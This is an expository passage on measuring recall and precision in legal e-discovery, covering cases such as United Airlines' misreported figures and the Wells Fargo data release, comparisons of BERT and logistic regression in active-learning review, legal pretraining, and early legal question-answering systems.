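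Cormack and Grossman's interest in the method is a fair reason for caution. They designed it, helped to run the track that tested it, and wrote the topics for the Bush emails with their fellow organisers. In 2021 Grossman disclosed that she headed a law and consulting firm specialising in discovery. But they published the software for the 2014 experiment and the baseline, so a competitor could run the same tests, and NIST's assessors judged the Bush emails. Lupu's failure to beat the baseline is useful evidence because he was trying to improve on it. Most of the positive evidence, however, comes from the pair themselves, and their openness doesn't rule out bias in the choice of documents the assessors judged.

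Vendors made large claims of their own, and Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, compared them to sellers of patent medicine. They objected to vendors who reported the recall of a program alone when the review also included a keyword search beforehand and human reading afterwards. If the keywords keep 70% of the responsive documents, the program selects 80% of those, and the reviewers recognise 75% of what they see, then recall for the whole review is:

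0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42%

Each percentage in this calculation has to be measured on the documents that reach that stage. If a vendor measures its program's recall on the whole collection, multiplying the percentages may underestimate the recall of the whole review, because documents that contain obvious keywords are often easy for the program too. But the review's recall still can't exceed that of the stage with the lowest recall.

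They also criticised checks in which the person judging a sample knows how the first reviewer labelled each document, since that person may just agree. They warned that a product labelled "continuous active learning" might not follow the procedure tested in the experiments. They expected critics to answer with personal attacks, and asked for peer-reviewed experiments instead. That request is reasonable, but the article is a polemic against unnamed "purveyors and pundits" and tests no vendor's product, so it can't show which of their opponents' claims were false.

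## Two productions that went wrong: Wells Fargo in 2017 and United Airlines in 2018

Parties to a lawsuit also report recall and precision, and a mistake in their figures can create months of extra work for their opponents. In April 2018 United Airlines told its opponents that 58% of the documents its software had selected were responsive, when the true figure was about 17%.

### United's 3.5 million documents

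In *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation*, air passengers accused the four largest US airlines of conspiring to restrain trade. Southwest and American settled, leaving Delta and United as defendants. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2018) describes what happened when United used trained software to choose which documents to hand over. The court was deciding only whether to give the plaintiffs more time, so it did not rule on whether United's review was adequate.

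In March 2018 United and the plaintiffs agreed on how United would test its program. United would aim for at least 75% recall, and for more if it could achieve that with "a reasonable level of precision". It would measure recall and precision on a control set of documents with known labels. Human reviewers would then judge a separate validation sample, and United would give the plaintiffs the number of true positives, false positives and false negatives in it. United sent both sets of results on 27 April, one business day before its deadline for handing over the documents.

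| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Control set, as United reported it | 85% | 58% |
| Validation sample, as the plaintiffs calculated it from United's counts | 97.4% | 16.7% |

The plaintiffs asked about the difference, and the two sides corresponded until late July. United then admitted that it had misreported the control-set figures and that the correct ones were consistent with the validation sample. The opinion does not explain how the mistake happened.

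United handed over about 3.5 million documents, nearly four times as many as its reported figures implied. An estimated 600,000 of them were responsive. At 97.4% recall, the whole collection would have contained about 616,000 responsive documents (600,000 / 0.974). At the reported 85% recall and 58% precision, the review would have found 524,000 of those, and United would have handed over about 900,000 documents in total (524,000 / 0.58). The actual production contained more of the responsive documents, but also 2.9 million irrelevant ones instead of about 380,000.

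The low precision and the false report were separate problems. At the cut-off United used, five out of six documents the program selected were irrelevant, and an accurate report would not have changed that. If it had come early enough, though, it might have led the plaintiffs to ask for a higher cut-off. The reporting error would also explain the size of the production if United relied on the wrong figures when it chose the cut-off, but the opinion does not settle whether it did. It isn't clear that any cut-off would have given 85% recall at 58% precision. The parties discussed marking the documents that United would have produced at a higher precision, but disagreed about whether this would work.

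United argued that the plaintiffs "got what they bargained for" because they had pressed for high recall and approved a target of 85% without asking about precision. The court pointed out that the agreement mentioned precision. United also said the plaintiffs could have objected in April, since they already had the counts from the validation sample. Those counts did expose the error, which is a good reason to require counts as well as percentages. But one business day was hardly enough time to retrain a program or renegotiate a cut-off.

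The airlines had together handed over about 6 million documents, twice as many as the plaintiffs expected, and the plaintiffs had 70 lawyers reading them. Delta estimated the review time by assuming a speed of three documents a minute. At that speed, 70 lawyers working 40 hours a week would finish in about 12 weeks. At 25 documents an hour, the top of the range that Oard and Webber reported for reviewers in public tests, they would need about 86 weeks. Two veterans of the Legal Track gave evidence. Maura Grossman, for the plaintiffs, called Delta's analysis unreasonable, and David Lewis submitted a declaration for United. In September the court extended the deadlines by six months and said it would consider no further extensions.

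### Estimating what a review missed

The plaintiffs could eventually have checked United's precision by reading the documents they received, but not its recall, because United did not hand over the documents it had discarded. The usual way to check recall is to sample the discarded documents and estimate elusion, the share that are responsive.

Suppose a party hands over 100,000 documents, of which 60,000 are responsive, and discards 900,000. Its lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and find 15 responsive ones.

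- Elusion: 15 / 1,500 = 1%
- Estimated number of missed documents: 1% × 900,000 = 9,000
- Estimated recall: 60,000 / (60,000 + 9,000) = 87%

Another sample of the same size could easily have contained ten responsive documents, or twenty. The exact 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, which means between about 5,000 and 14,800 missed documents. A blog post, e-Discovery Team's *Introducing “ei-Recall”* (2015), explains how to turn this into a range for recall by putting each end into the formula:

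- Lowest recall: 60,000 / (60,000 + 14,800) = 80%
- Highest recall: 60,000 / (60,000 + 5,000) = 92%

An elusion estimate of 1%, plus or minus half a percentage point, gives a range for recall that is 12 points wide. This calculation treats the 60,000 as exact, but that figure is usually an estimate too, which makes the range wider.

Elusion also means little without knowing how many responsive documents the review found. In every case in the table, the party discards 900,000 documents, and 15 of the 1,500 sampled are responsive.

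| Responsive documents found | Estimated prevalence in the collection | Estimated recall | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 6.9% | 87% | 80% to 92% |
| 9,000 | 1.8% | 50% | 38% to 64% |
| 3,000 | 1.2% | 25% | 17% to 37% |

If 1% of a collection is responsive, a program that discards everything has an elusion of 1% and a recall of zero.

A sample with no responsive documents does not prove that the review was complete either. If 1,800 of the 900,000 discarded documents (0.2%) were responsive, a sample of 1,500 would still have a 5% chance of containing none (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰). Missing 1,800 would hardly matter to a party that had found 60,000 responsive documents, but if it had found only 600, its recall could be as low as 25%.

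An article from ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, gives a more favourable example at low prevalence. Reviewers find three responsive documents in a sample of 1,078, which puts the number missed between 60 and 810 and recall between 83% and 99%. The article calls this range adequate, but it assumes that the reviewers judge the sample with perfect accuracy, which is hard to accept given how much reviewers disagreed in earlier studies.

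There is also some confusion about which documents to sample. In an Illinois case summarised by the law firm Sidley, a court-appointed special master included in the sample both the documents that the search terms had missed and those that reviewers had read and rejected. In continuous active learning, however, parties often sample only the documents that nobody has read, which cannot reveal responsive documents that reviewers wrongly rejected.

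### The Broiler Chicken protocol

In January 2018, a few months before United's production, a federal court in Chicago ordered a more thorough test in an antitrust case over the sale of chickens. Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, issued the order as magistrate judge, and Grossman signed it as special master, a specialist whom a court appoints to supervise part of a case. When a party believes its review is complete, it must do the following:

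1. Divide the collection into documents that the review identified as responsive, documents that a person read and rejected, and documents that the software excluded from reading.
2. Draw random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from these groups.
3. Mix the 3,000 documents together, with no indication of where each came from or how anyone had classified it.
4. Have a lawyer who knows the case judge every document in the mixed sample.
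5. Use the results to estimate the number of responsive documents in each group, and divide the number in the first group by the total.

The lawyer may have taken part in the original review. Mixing the samples hides which one each document came from, so the lawyer can judge it blind. This is impossible when every document comes from the discard pile.

The order treats an estimated recall of about 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but does not set that range as a passing score. The opponent also receives copies of the responsive documents in the sample that the review missed, except privileged ones, and can see whether they add anything new, since one email about prices would matter more than twenty copies of a routine newsletter. A party that reviews everything by hand must undergo the same test, with 2,500 documents from the rejected pile instead of the two samples of 500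 and 2,000. This requirement addresses Peck's concern in Rio Tinto that courts might hold software to a higher standard than people.

In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, a consultant who has advised plaintiffs in several large cases, gives an example of the difference this makes. Reviewers accept 250,000 documents and reject 750,000, while another 4 million go unread.

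| Group | Size | Responsive in sample | Estimated number responsive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by reviewers | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Rejected by reviewers | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

If the party samples only the unread documents and assumes that every reviewer was right, its recall appears to be 76% (250,000 / 330,000). With all three samples, recall is 37% (225,000 / 605,000).

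Most of this difference comes from Forrest's assumption that 40% of the documents the reviewers rejected were responsive, which would mean the review was very poor. If only 5% were responsive, recall would be about 66%. That is still ten points below the estimate from the unread documents alone, and below the range in the order. With samples of this size, the 95% range would be roughly 60% to 71%, so the party could not be sure whether recall was above or below 70%. The order does not require the party to report this uncertainty.

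Evidence from practice also shows large differences. Forrest cites five results from the 2024 comparison of review tools in an Irish lawsuit, in which the usual elusion method gave recall 16 to 36 points higher than samples from all the groups did. The largest gap was between 91% and 55%. He selected these examples, and the researchers included Grossman and Cormack, who had an interest in one of the programs. But a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a similar problem in a review that used active learning. Recall was 100% according to a sample of the discarded documents, but 64% when an expert judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions. The program had sent responsive documents to contract reviewers, who then rejected them.

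Some judges have ordered the Broiler Chicken test against a party's wishes. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that in April 2025 Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh ruled on how the pharmacy benefit company Express Scripts should validate a review done by continuous active learning. Express Scripts had proposed a test based on an elusion sample. Singh was reluctant to impose an opponent's method, but she found that the company had not shown its own to be reasonable and ordered it to follow the Broiler Chicken protocol. Forrest, who had advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases, says another court did much the same in a case against Uber.

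The protocol's one large gap is that it assumes the collection was complete when the review began. Like the vendors' figures that Grossman and Cormack criticised, its recall estimate therefore leaves out responsive documents that keyword searches removed beforehand.

### The Wells Fargo emails

Recall tests can reveal documents that a party should have handed over, but not those it should have withheld. Keeling and colleagues warn that a party may disclose confidential material by mistake when nobody reads the documents a program selects. They cite a 2012 survey of top law firms and company lawyers in which 66% said this risk would inhibit their use of predictive coding. In 2017, however, Wells Fargo released the details of tens of thousands of clients after an ordinary keyword search and a lawyer's review.

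Gary Sinderbrand, a former Wells Fargo employee, was suing his brother, who still worked there, for defamation. The bank was not a party to the lawsuit, but in February 2017 Sinderbrand's lawyer subpoenaed it for emails. According to Mintz's *Monkey See… Now, How NOT To Do* (2017), a law firm's account of the incident, the bank agreed to search four mailboxes. An outside company ran the searches, and one of the bank's outside lawyers used that company's software to review the results. On 6 July she sent Sinderbrand's lawyer 1.4 gigabytes of material, including spreadsheets with the names, social security numbers and investment details of about 50,000 clients.

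In her explanation to the court, quoted in the trade newspaper CU Times (2017), she said she had been using a view that showed only a limited number of documents at a time and had mistaken these for the complete set. "I only reviewed the first thousand documents," she said. Mintz puts the search results at about 2,500 emails. If both figures count the same things, about 1,500 went out unread.

The display limit led to the release only because the lawyer had arranged for the company to withhold the documents she marked as privileged or confidential and release the rest, including any she had never opened. If the company had released only documents she had marked as safe, the same misunderstanding would have led to an incomplete production, which the bank could have corrected later without exposing its clients.

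A different display would not have prevented some other mistakes. She had marked some documents for redaction, but nobody blacked out the confidential passages before the documents were sent out. She said she had "misunderstood the role of the vendor" and might also have mislabeled some documents she did read.

Her first reports were also wrong. In a letter of 21 July, she told the court that she had reviewed "each and every email". She corrected this three days later. Sinderbrand's lawyers, Zeisler, Sullivan and Liddle (2017), quote the letter in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Order to Show Cause*. They were attacking her conduct, but both statements are her own. She made the error because the display led her to believe she had seen everything. At United, by contrast, the plaintiffs found the error by comparing the report with a separate sample.

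The bank had sent the files without a confidentiality agreement or protective order to restrict their use, so it had to ask two courts for help. The New Jersey court ordered Sinderbrand and his lawyers to surrender the disc and delete their copies. Mintz's *The Wells Fargo PII Epic Fail* (2017) reports that a New York judge granted the bank an injunction on 10 August. By then the *New York Times* had seen large parts of the data. Even an agreement to return documents sent by mistake may not fully protect a party. Keeling and colleagues cite an Ohio case in which a party with such an agreement still lost its right to withhold 43 privileged documents.

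A recall test would not have revealed the problem, since handing over unread documents can only raise recall. Comparing the number of documents the lawyer had marked or approved with the number in the search results might have, because the two should have matched. Reading a random sample of the outgoing documents would also have helped. If only 1% of them contained client data, a sample of 500 would have had less than a 1% chance of missing them all (0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.7%). The Broiler Chicken protocol includes a sample of this size, which the expert checks for privilege as well as responsiveness, but the order allows a party to run the test after it has handed over the documents.

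## BERT against word counts: neural models in document review after 2017

Most review software of the 2010s scored a document by adding up the learned weights of its words. After 2017, neural networks overtook this approach on many language tasks, and some discovery vendors began to use them. Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) knew of no published test of these networks in an active-learning review, so they ran one in *Goldilocks*. They compared BERT, a pretrained neural model, with logistic regression, a standard method for learning word weights. BERT somewhat reduced the reading needed for news articles, but only in some settings, and logistic regression did much better on Jeb Bush's emails.

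### From word vectors to BERT

A word-count classifier treats "accident" and "collision" as no more related than "accident" and "lunch". Word vectors were an early remedy. A program uses a large amount of text to give each word a list of numbers, often 300 of them, so that words with similar surroundings get similar lists. A classifier trained on documents about an "accident" can then give a higher score to one about a "collision". But each word has only one vector, so "charge" has the same numbers whether it means an electrical charge or a criminal one.

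Attention lets the surrounding words change the vector. In 2017 Google researchers built a new kind of network, the transformer, around this idea. For each word in a passage, the network calculates a set of weights that add up to 1, then mixes the vectors of all the words in those proportions. In "the battery lost its charge", a simplified calculation for the last word might be:

new vector for "charge" = 0.5 × "battery" + 0.3 × "charge" + 0.2 × the other words

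In "the prosecutor dropped the charge", "prosecutor" would get the large weight, so "charge" would end up with a different vector.

The standard version of BERT, which Google released in 2018, repeats this step in twelve layers and has about 110 million adjustable numbers. It is trained in two stages. For pretraining, Google took English books and Wikipedia, hid 15% of the words, and adjusted the network until it became good at guessing them. Nobody had to label anything, because the hidden words were the answers. In fine-tuning, a user continues the training on labelled examples for a particular task, such as responsive and non-responsive emails. Google published the pretrained model, so most users only need to run the second stage.

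### How BERT scores one email

1. The program joins the subject line and the body and splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000.
2. It adds a special marker at the front and discards everything after the first 512 tokens, or roughly 350 to 400 words of ordinary English.
3. It turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers.
4. The twelve layers of attention repeatedly mix these vectors.
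5. The program takes the marker's final vector, h₁ to h₇₆₈, and calculates a score: b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈.

The last step has the same form as the word-count score, but the 768 numbers do not stand for particular words, and fine-tuning also changes the millions of numbers that produce them.

Discarding the end of a long document is common. *The Right Model for the Job* (2024), a comparison of legal text classifiers, truncated long documents for every transformer it tested. Yang and colleagues thought emails would lose little, because the newest message comes first and the rest often repeats earlier ones. That is reasonable for a short email, but truncation would remove a responsive clause on page 30 of an attached contract before BERT processed it, while a word-count classifier would process the whole document.

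BERT is also slow. Yang and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to score roughly 150,000 documents, and active learning requires new scores after every batch. A review of 20 rounds took about 18 hours of computing on graphics processors. Logistic regression took 20 to 25 seconds on an ordinary processor.

### The Goldilocks experiment

Yang and colleagues used two collections that were already labeled, 160,833 Reuters news stories in 45 subject categories and 137,062 of the Bush emails, with 44 topics from the Total Recall Track. The news stories resembled the polished prose BERT was pretrained on, while the emails varied widely in style and were full of references to Florida people, places and local issues.

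Each simulated review started with one relevant document, chosen at random. In every later round the program picked 200 documents, either the highest-scoring ones, as in continuous active learning, or the most uncertain ones.

Before some of the reviews, Yang and colleagues also pretrained BERT further on the collection itself. They hid words in the emails or news stories and trained BERT to guess them, going through the collection one, two, five or ten times. This needed no labels, but each pass took more than an hour and a half.

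Yang and colleagues measured the work needed to reach 80% recall by adding the number of documents lawyers had labelled for training to the number they would still have to read, starting from the top of the ranking. Suppose 1,000 documents are relevant and lawyers have labelled 2,000, including 500 relevant ones. They need another 300 to reach 80%. If they must read the 700 highest-ranked unread documents to find them, the total is 2,700. In a second version, each training document counted ten times as much, as it might if a senior lawyer had to label it, and the total would be 10 × 2,000 + 700 = 20,700. The researchers calculated the total after every round and kept the lowest, which real lawyers could identify only with hindsight.

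The table gives BERT's cost divided by that of logistic regression, averaged over the topics. A figure below 1 means that BERT was cheaper.

| Extra passes over the collection | News: highest-scoring first, equal costs | News: most uncertain first, expensive training | Emails: highest-scoring first, equal costs | Emails: most uncertain first, expensive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.31 | 0.87 | 6.88 | 2.19 |
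| 1 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 4.68 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 0.89 | 3.26 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 1.17 | 0.84 | 3.26 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 0.88 | 3.92 | 1.36 |

Yang and colleagues report in their summary that BERT cut review costs on the news stories by 10% to 15% when training documents were expensive and the program picked those whose classification was uncertain. In ordinary continuous active learning with equal costs, BERT required 17% to 31% more reading, even on the kind of text that suited it best.

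On the emails, BERT had higher review costs than logistic regression in every setting. Extra pretraining narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. The very high ratios call for some caution because most of the cost differences were not statistically significant. The tests compared numbers of documents, while the table averages ratios, so a few topics on which logistic regression required very little review could have raised the averages.

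The title refers to the search for just the right amount of extra pretraining. Five passes were best for the news stories overall, but the best number varied by topic. With uncertainty sampling and expensive training, the best number for difficult topics was five if they were rare, zero if they were of medium prevalence, and ten if they were common. A lawyer starting a new case can't know which number to choose, because comparing them requires the labeling work that the software is supposed to save.

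### What the reproduction changed

Mao, Koopman and Zuccon (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study of Goldilocks*, repeated the experiment with their own random samples of the same two collections. Logistic regression again outperformed BERT on the emails, now by statistically significant margins in most settings. When reviewers read the highest-scoring documents first and every document cost the same to review, BERT required at least 2.7 times as much reading as logistic regression, regardless of how much extra pretraining it had.

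The news results changed more in the reproduction. In continuous active learning, when every document cost the same to review, BERT without extra pretraining cost 72% more than logistic regression. After ten passes of extra pretraining it cost 18% less, whereas in the original study it had cost more at every setting. None of the savings in the reproduction was statistically significant.

The two studies also reached different conclusions about which topics suit BERT. Yang and colleagues found it most useful for difficult topics. For five difficult topics of medium prevalence, it cut the cost of continuous active learning by 23% to 38% when training was expensive. In the reproduction, it raised the cost for the same five topics by 59% to 133%, and the savings came mostly on easier topics.

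Chance may explain much of this disagreement. Yang and Lewis (2022), who describe free software for such experiments in *TARexp*, warn that results depend strongly on the topic, the starting documents and even the random numbers a program uses. The original study ran each setting only once per topic, and five topics is a small sample. The findings on groups of topics are therefore too unstable to guide a lawyer's choice of software, but both studies found the same result on the emails.

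Mao and colleagues also cut the computing time to about an hour per review, or about three minutes per round, mainly by storing numbers less precisely and using newer processors. Yang and colleagues had estimated that lawyers take about half a day to read each batch, so three minutes would hardly delay a real review.

Another test used medical reviews, in which researchers look for every study relevant to a clinical question. Mao and colleagues replaced BERT with BioLinkBERT, a model already pretrained on medical abstracts. Without further pretraining, it ranked documents better than logistic regression on all six sets of reviews. In continuous active learning, it cost between 33% less and 2% more than logistic regression when all documents cost the same to review. When training documents cost ten times as much as the others, it was more expensive on all six sets.

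These results suggest that pretraining on suitable text matters more than extra passes over the collection. They also complicate Yang and colleagues' explanation that BERT failed on the emails because the emails differed from its pretraining text. Medical abstracts also differ from Wikipedia, yet ordinary BERT came much closer to logistic regression on them. BERT may also have failed on the emails because their topics were easy to recognise from the words used. When logistic regression picked the highest-scoring documents, about 90% of the top R documents in its final ranking were relevant, where R is the number of relevant documents for the topic, so BERT had little room to do better.

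### Pretraining on legal text

If pretraining on medical text helps with medical documents, pretraining on legal text might help with legal ones. *LEGAL-BERT* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2020) tested three approaches: using BERT unchanged, continuing its pretraining on legal text, and pretraining a new model from scratch with its own vocabulary. The researchers collected 12 gigabytes of legislation, court cases and contracts.

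The legal models usually did better, but only slightly. The gain was 0.2% when labelling EU laws by subject and 0.8% when predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. It rose to 2.5% on the harder task of predicting which articles of the human rights convention a state had violated. It was between 1.1% and 1.8% when finding details such as parties and dates in contracts. A smaller legal model, about a third of BERT's size, did almost as well as the full one and trained about four times faster.

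Such small gains puzzled researchers, since lawyers spend years learning the language of law. In *When Does Pretraining Help?* (2021), Zheng, Guha and colleagues suspected that the existing tests were too easy or too unlike the text used for pretraining. They built a harder test, CaseHOLD, from 53,137 passages in which an American judge cites an earlier case. The model receives the passage and must choose which of five similar statements gives the earlier case's holding, meaning the legal rule the court applied to the facts. A law student who tried a pilot version got 94% right.

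The 2021 paper "When Does Pretraining Help?" introduced legal models pretrained on 3.4 million American court decisions. Since any model might improve with more training, it also compared them with a version of BERT trained on general text for twice as long as the original. The table gives F1 scores on CaseHOLD and two older tests.

| Model | Does a sentence overrule an earlier case? | Is a consumer contract term potentially unfair? | CaseHOLD |
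|---|---|---|---|
| Older neural network with word vectors | 91.0% | 71.2% | 39.9% |
| BERT | 95.8% | 72.2% | 61.3% |
| BERT, trained twice as long | 95.8% | 77.3% | 62.3% |
| Legal pretraining, BERT's vocabulary | 96.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Legal pretraining, legal vocabulary | 97.4% | 78.7% | 69.5% |

Legal pretraining helped most on CaseHOLD, which was difficult and used the same kind of text as the pretraining. Even the older network did well on the test of detecting overruled cases, because judges who overrule a case usually say so in plain words. On the unfair terms test, an earlier program that used only word counts had reached 76.9%, higher than standard BERT and close to the version trained for twice as long.

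Legal pretraining also helped more when labels were scarce. It improved the CaseHOLD score by about 18 percentage points with only one training example and by about six with the full training set. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from recognising case names that had appeared beside similar holdings in the pretraining text. That would still be useful for legal research, but probably less so for reviewing a company's internal emails, which contain few case citations.

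Discovery meets only some of the conditions under which legal pretraining helped. Labels are scarce at the start of a review, which favours a pretrained model. But most of the documents are business messages, such as engineers' emails about a faulty part, and pretraining on judges' writing may help very little with these. Neither study pretrained its models on email or tested them in an active-learning review.

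### Why benchmark gains did not carry over

In general language benchmarks, a model is usually trained once on thousands of labelled examples and then tested on new text. A legal review starts with a handful of labels, and the program ranks a fixed collection that it can search from the beginning. As lawyers label documents, the program learns which words matter in that collection, so it needs less general knowledge of English. BERT also has far more parameters to fit than logistic regression. On the medical reviews, Mao and colleagues found that BERT needed more labelled documents than logistic regression to reach the same recall.

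The program also has to be retrained after every batch. The finished model usually has no further use, because the next case concerns different documents and the model might leak confidential information from the previous case. A company that classifies millions of customer messages can spread the cost of training over all of them, but a law firm has to recover it from a single review.

Unusual vocabulary makes the problem worse. According to *Toward Improving Attentive Neural Networks in Legal Text Processing* (2022), BERT splits even "rescinded" into three pieces, while a model with a legal vocabulary splits it into two. Product codes, nicknames and surnames are rarer still. A word-count classifier can give such a term its own weight as soon as it appears in a labelled document, whereas BERT has to learn the same connection through a combination of fragments.

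The demand for high recall also changes which ranking is best. Suppose a collection has 100 responsive documents. One program ranks 70 of them in the first 70 places, but the 80th is in place 5,000. Another ranks 70 of them in the first 100 places, and the 80th is in place 400. The first program is better at the top of the list, but lawyers using it would have to read more than twelve times as many documents to reach 80% recall.

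### Combining the two, and the comparisons of 2026

In a later experiment, *Contextualization with SPLADE for High Recall Retrieval*, Yang (2024) used BERT's knowledge without retraining the model. The experiment used SPLADE, a version of BERT already trained for search, to turn each document into a list of weighted vocabulary words. The list can include related words that the document never uses. An email about an "unfortunate situation" might, for example, get some weight for "accident". The program runs SPLADE once on each document, and after every batch it retrains only a logistic regression on the weights.

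Yang tested this on the full news and email collections, with ten random starts per topic. In continuous active learning, SPLADE alone reduced the cost by 5% on the emails and slightly increased it on the news stories. Averaging its predictions with those of a word-count classifier saved 17% on the emails and 10% on the news stories. With uncertainty sampling and expensive training, the combination saved 25% on the emails and 27% on the news stories. The word counts evidently contained information that SPLADE's weights had lost.

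The training for search was essential. When Yang produced the word weights with a larger BERT model that lacked this training, the cost was 88% higher than with word counts on the emails and 20% higher on the news stories. In all these simulations, reviewers made no mistakes and stopped at exactly 80% recall, so the results measure the quality of the ranking rather than the savings a law firm would get.

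A model can also score well on average yet miss nearly all documents of one kind. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained a smaller relative of BERT to recognise hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a collection of online comments. In one test, all the initial examples of hate speech targeted Muslims, as might happen if they came from a keyword search. After training by uncertainty sampling, the model recognised only 2% of the hate speech against other groups. Another method, which picks documents unlike those already labelled, raised this to 55%.

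This is a warning for reviews that start from a narrow keyword search, but it doesn't show that word counts would have done better, because Silcock and Löwe did not test them. They also did not test a method that always picks the highest-scoring documents. On news articles, almost every method they tried found the missing group.

By 2026 the main rivals to word counts were much larger models that follow written instructions. In a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, a team using active learning found 64% of the responsive documents in a set of 45,004 from opioid litigation. Redgrave also tested a generative model on the same set, and Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that it found 88%. Robert Keeling, an author of the study, called the study independent in *Results Are In*, an article on the website of Relativity, which sells the generative tool.

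In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) object that the two figures measure different things, because reviewers had filtered the active-learning program's choices but not the generative model's. With the reviewers' decisions applied to both, recall was 64% for active learning and 59.5% for the generative model. Without human filtering, recall was 97% for active learning and 88% for the generative model, but the active-learning program had by then selected about three quarters of the collection.

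Cormack and Grossman then trained a version of their Total Recall baseline on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions. Its results were about as good as the generative model's, and it trained and ran in eight seconds once the documents had been converted into numbers. However, they had designed this method themselves. The expert's sample also contained only 73 responsive documents, so the generative model's true recall could have been from 78% to 94%, and a difference of several points between the two methods could easily have gone unnoticed.

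## Answering legal questions: ResPubliQA, COLIEE and Ross Intelligence

Legal question-answering software takes a question in ordinary language and returns a passage or a short answer. Unlike a document review, it can succeed by finding just the right text, though it may also have to infer the answer from that text.

Many early systems divided the work into stages. *Priberam's question answering system for Portuguese* (Amaral, Figueira and colleagues, 2005) describes one for general text that analysed the question, retrieved documents and sentences, and extracted an answer. Given "When was Mr X arrested?", such a program first identifies the answer type as a date and the search terms as "X" and "arrested". It then ranks sentences containing those words and picks a date from one of the best. The retrieval stage is ordinary search, so it has the weakness that Blair and Maron found in STAIRS.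 If the police report uses "detained" instead of "arrested", the program may not retrieve the sentence with the date.

### Turning court decisions into facts

Two researchers at the University of Évora tried to avoid this dependence on wording. The system that Quaresma and Rodrigues describe in *A Question Answer System for Legal Information Retrieval* (2005) converted documents into a database of facts and answered questions by logical inference. They wanted Portuguese investigators to be able to ask who had been arrested for dealing drugs in a given case, or how often someone had been accused. One of their examples is a sentence saying that a person called A. drives with an alcohol level of 2.15. The program handles it as follows:

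1. A parser works out the grammar of the sentence.
2. The program rewrites the sentence as a list of simple conditions: something is named A., it drives, and it is linked by "with" to a rate of alcohol of 2.15.
3. It compares these conditions with an ontology, a formal list of the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. The ontology links people who drive to their blood alcohol, so the program concludes that A. is a person who drove with a level of 2.15.
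4. It stores this in a database, along with the document and sentence it came from.

The program takes a question through the same steps, turning "Who committed a homicide because they were driving drunk?" into a search for a person who committed a homicide and drove with an alcohol level above 0.5. It looks for a database entry that meets these conditions and returns the person's name and the source, even if no document contains the word "drunk".

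The method depends on every step being right. Many sentences have more than one reading, and the program kept only the first reading it produced because storing them all would have taken too much time and space. It did not yet connect pronouns to the people they referred to. Quaresma and Rodrigues had also restricted answers to people and things introduced in the same sentence, so if one sentence of a judgment gave the driver's alcohol level and the next described the death, the program could not combine them.

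Quaresma and Rodrigues ran the system on 180,000 decisions and opinions from Portuguese courts and the Attorney General's office, but had no final results for legal questions. Their only scores came from 200 general questions about newspaper articles, set and marked by a jury. The system answered 50 (25%) correctly. Another 3 answers were correct but unsupported by the source, 22 had too many or too few words, and 20 were wrong. It found no answer to the other 105 questions. They blamed most of the failures on gaps in the ontology, and said preliminary results on legal texts looked similar.

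The program was therefore right in 50 of the 95 cases it answered, about 53%. An investigator could check each answer against the sentence it came from, and giving no name is less dangerous than giving a wrong one. But someone would have had to extend the ontology to every subject investigators asked about. A much later survey, *Question Answering Techniques for Portuguese Legal Documents*, found that legal specialists had seldom evaluated such systems and that no benchmark datasets existed for Portuguese. It also found that few systems properly handled the dates between which a law is in force.

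### ResPubliQA and the credit for declining to answer

ResPubliQA was a public test of question answering on European Union documents, run in 2009 and 2010 at the Cross Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), a European counterpart of TREC. One aim was to find out whether systems tuned for news could handle legal text. A program had to return one paragraph that completely answered the question (Peñas, Forner and colleagues, *Overview of ResPubliQA 2009*). In 2010 the organisers added a harder exercise in which the program also had to mark the exact words of the answer within the paragraph (*Overview of ResPubliQA 2010*).

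Programs could decline to answer, and the scoring gave them some credit for it. The measure, called c@1, is:

c@1 = (R + U × R / n) / n

Here n is the number of questions, R is the number answered correctly, and U is the number left unanswered. Each unanswered question adds R/n of a point, where R/n is the program's ordinary accuracy. Suppose a program is given 500 questions, answers 250 correctly and 150 wrongly, and leaves 100 unanswered. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, so each unanswered question adds half a point, and its c@1 is (250 + 50) / 500 = 60%. A program that leaves every question unanswered scores zero, because R is zero.

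The Évora system's c@1 would be 38% instead of 25% if the 105 questions for which it found nothing counted as declined: (50 + 105 × 0.25) / 200.

The measure gives a program a modest reward for leaving a question unanswered when it is likely to be wrong. In the example with 500 questions, the program would gain by answering one more question whenever its chance of being right was above about 42%. Few lawyers would want advice with so low a chance of being right. The measure also treats all wrong answers alike, although one that cites a plausible but inapplicable rule is much more likely to mislead somebody than one that is obviously off the subject.

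The organisers also ran plain search programs as baselines, which ranked paragraphs with a word-weighting formula like those Salton had recommended and always returned the top one. In 2009 the best English entry had a c@1 of 61%, against 53% for the better of two baselines, and several entries scored below both. The gap was wider in Romanian, where the best entry reached 68% and the baseline 44%. Careful language processing could therefore improve results a good deal, but adding it to a search engine could also make them worse.

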